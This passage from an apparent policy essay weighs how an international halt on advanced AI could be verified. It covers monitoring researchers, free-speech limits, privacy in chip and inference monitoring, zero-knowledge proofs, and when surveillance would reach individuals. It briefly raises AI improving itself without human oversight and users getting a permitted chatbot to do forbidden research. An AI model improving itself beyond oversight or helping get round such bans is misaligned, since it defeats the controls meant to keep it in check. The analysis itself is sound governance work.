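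Even at the smallest scale, monitoring researchers differs from inspecting a building. A company can end inspections by leaving the regulated business, but a researcher who leaves the field still has the knowledge, so the draft also allows officials to interview former researchers. Inspectors can verify the number of chips in a building by counting them. They cannot check a person's ideas that way, so to investigate a suspicion they would want to see notes and messages and question colleagues. A warrant could still protect people, but a judge would find it harder to specify what the search should be for.

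Free speech is another difficulty. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law was constitutional, and the question is still open. AI researchers publish far more than nuclear weapons researchers do, and their field has many more harmless uses.

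A ban on AI research would involve the tracking of scientists that Barnard and colleagues expected in 1946 but that nuclear safeguards avoided, so the record of nuclear inspection is a poor guide to this part of the plan.

Gentler methods would help. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with publications and funding, since most researchers want a legal job and a good reputation. They also cite a center created in 1994 to keep Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects. Their draft protects whistleblowers from retaliation and offers them asylum, which gives individuals some power against their own government. But they admit that a few people working on a new kind of AI with ordinary computers might escape notice. A government that feared this enough would want to watch more people more closely, and Daley's cycle would repeat with researchers instead of machines.

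The plan also assumes that people do the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously good enough to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since, and by December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was discussing limits meant to stop AI from improving itself without human oversight. If someone could get a permitted chatbot to do forbidden research, officials would have to pay attention to what its users ask.

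### Whether inspectors can leave users' privacy alone

Critics of chip controls claim that no known mechanism can identify risky uses of AI chips without compromising everyone else's privacy, and that there is no real precedent for one in the history of computing. Whether they are right depends on what inspectors are looking for.

For large new training runs, the claim is mostly wrong. It assumes that verification requires a device that recognizes dangerous applications, but under a treaty that limits size, inspectors would only need to recognize large training runs. Slow connections between chips, or rerunning samples of the work on locked computers, could make this possible without anyone reading a conversation, although the reruns still need development. Such a treaty would protect privacy by ignoring what a model is for, so it would forbid a huge weather-prediction model as well as a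 huge chatbot unless the agency made an exception.

The critics have a better case on medium-sized training, which Scher and colleagues would allow after inspectors had examined all the code and data. If a group of hospitals did the training, the data would include patients' scans. Scher and colleagues require supervised access, a log of who saw what, and protection against copying. These rules are sensible, but patients would still have to trust officials to follow them. A computer that checked the data and reported only whether they were acceptable would be better, and Daley has this kind of equipment in mind.

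Critics are closest to being right about inference. Scher and colleagues reply that many AI companies already check whether users are trying to make biological weapons. This shows that companies can look for dangerous requests, but they do it by having software read what people type. Mistakes would also expose many innocent people's conversations. If users had a billion conversations a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000, officials or company staff would have 10,000 harmless conversations to read every day. Many would belong to biologists and AI researchers doing permitted work.

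Cryptography might keep the government out of most of this monitoring. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A company might in principle prove that it had run an approved filter on every conversation without showing inspectors any of them. Daley accepts that a well-designed proof can limit what inspectors learn, under stated assumptions. But the filter would still scan every conversation, and the proof would not restrict what it searched for. A government that could add "instructions for training a superintelligence" to the list of search targets could also add "plans for a protest".

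### Inspectors and rules that have to keep up

AI changes faster than weapons did. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 still largely work, while AI abilities change every 6 to 24 months. Inspection rules for AI would need constant revision, and they would usually be out of date if nearly 200 governments had to agree to every change. The obvious solution is to let a few officials change the rules, which would give those officials more power than the heads of the IAEA or the OPCW have.

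Recruiting inspectors may be easier than the pay gap between them and AI engineers suggests. A halt would put thousands of AI researchers out of work. Hiring some of them as inspectors would provide the expertise and give them less reason to join a secret project. But they would be judging the work of their former colleagues, and might expect to return to the industry when the halt ended.

### When monitoring would reach individuals

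Governments could confine monitoring to large data centers as long as:

- training a dangerous model still took at least thousands of chips working for weeks or months;
- new methods reduced that number slowly, or the treaty's limits left a wide margin;
- the models already in use could neither cause a catastrophe nor do much of the forbidden research when someone ran them;
- governments accepted some risk that a small project would escape them.

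If training came to need far less computing power, inspectors would have to look for small clusters, then single chips, and eventually home computers. If permitted models became dangerous to run, someone would have to check what people used them for. And if governments refused to accept any risk, they could justify watching almost anyone, even if training still required large clusters and permitted models remained safe to run.

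The research ban is different because it would reach individuals from the first day. A treaty could leave it out if the halt were short. At a threefold yearly improvement, the 16-chip limit would fall to about five chips after a year, so governments could probably suspend large training runs for that long without interviewing researchers. At 20-fold, the limit would fall below one chip within a year, and governments would have to rely on the safety margin. A halt that lasted decades would need either a research ban that worked almost perfectly or a way to monitor very small numbers of chips. Either would involve far more people than nuclear inspectors have ever dealt with.
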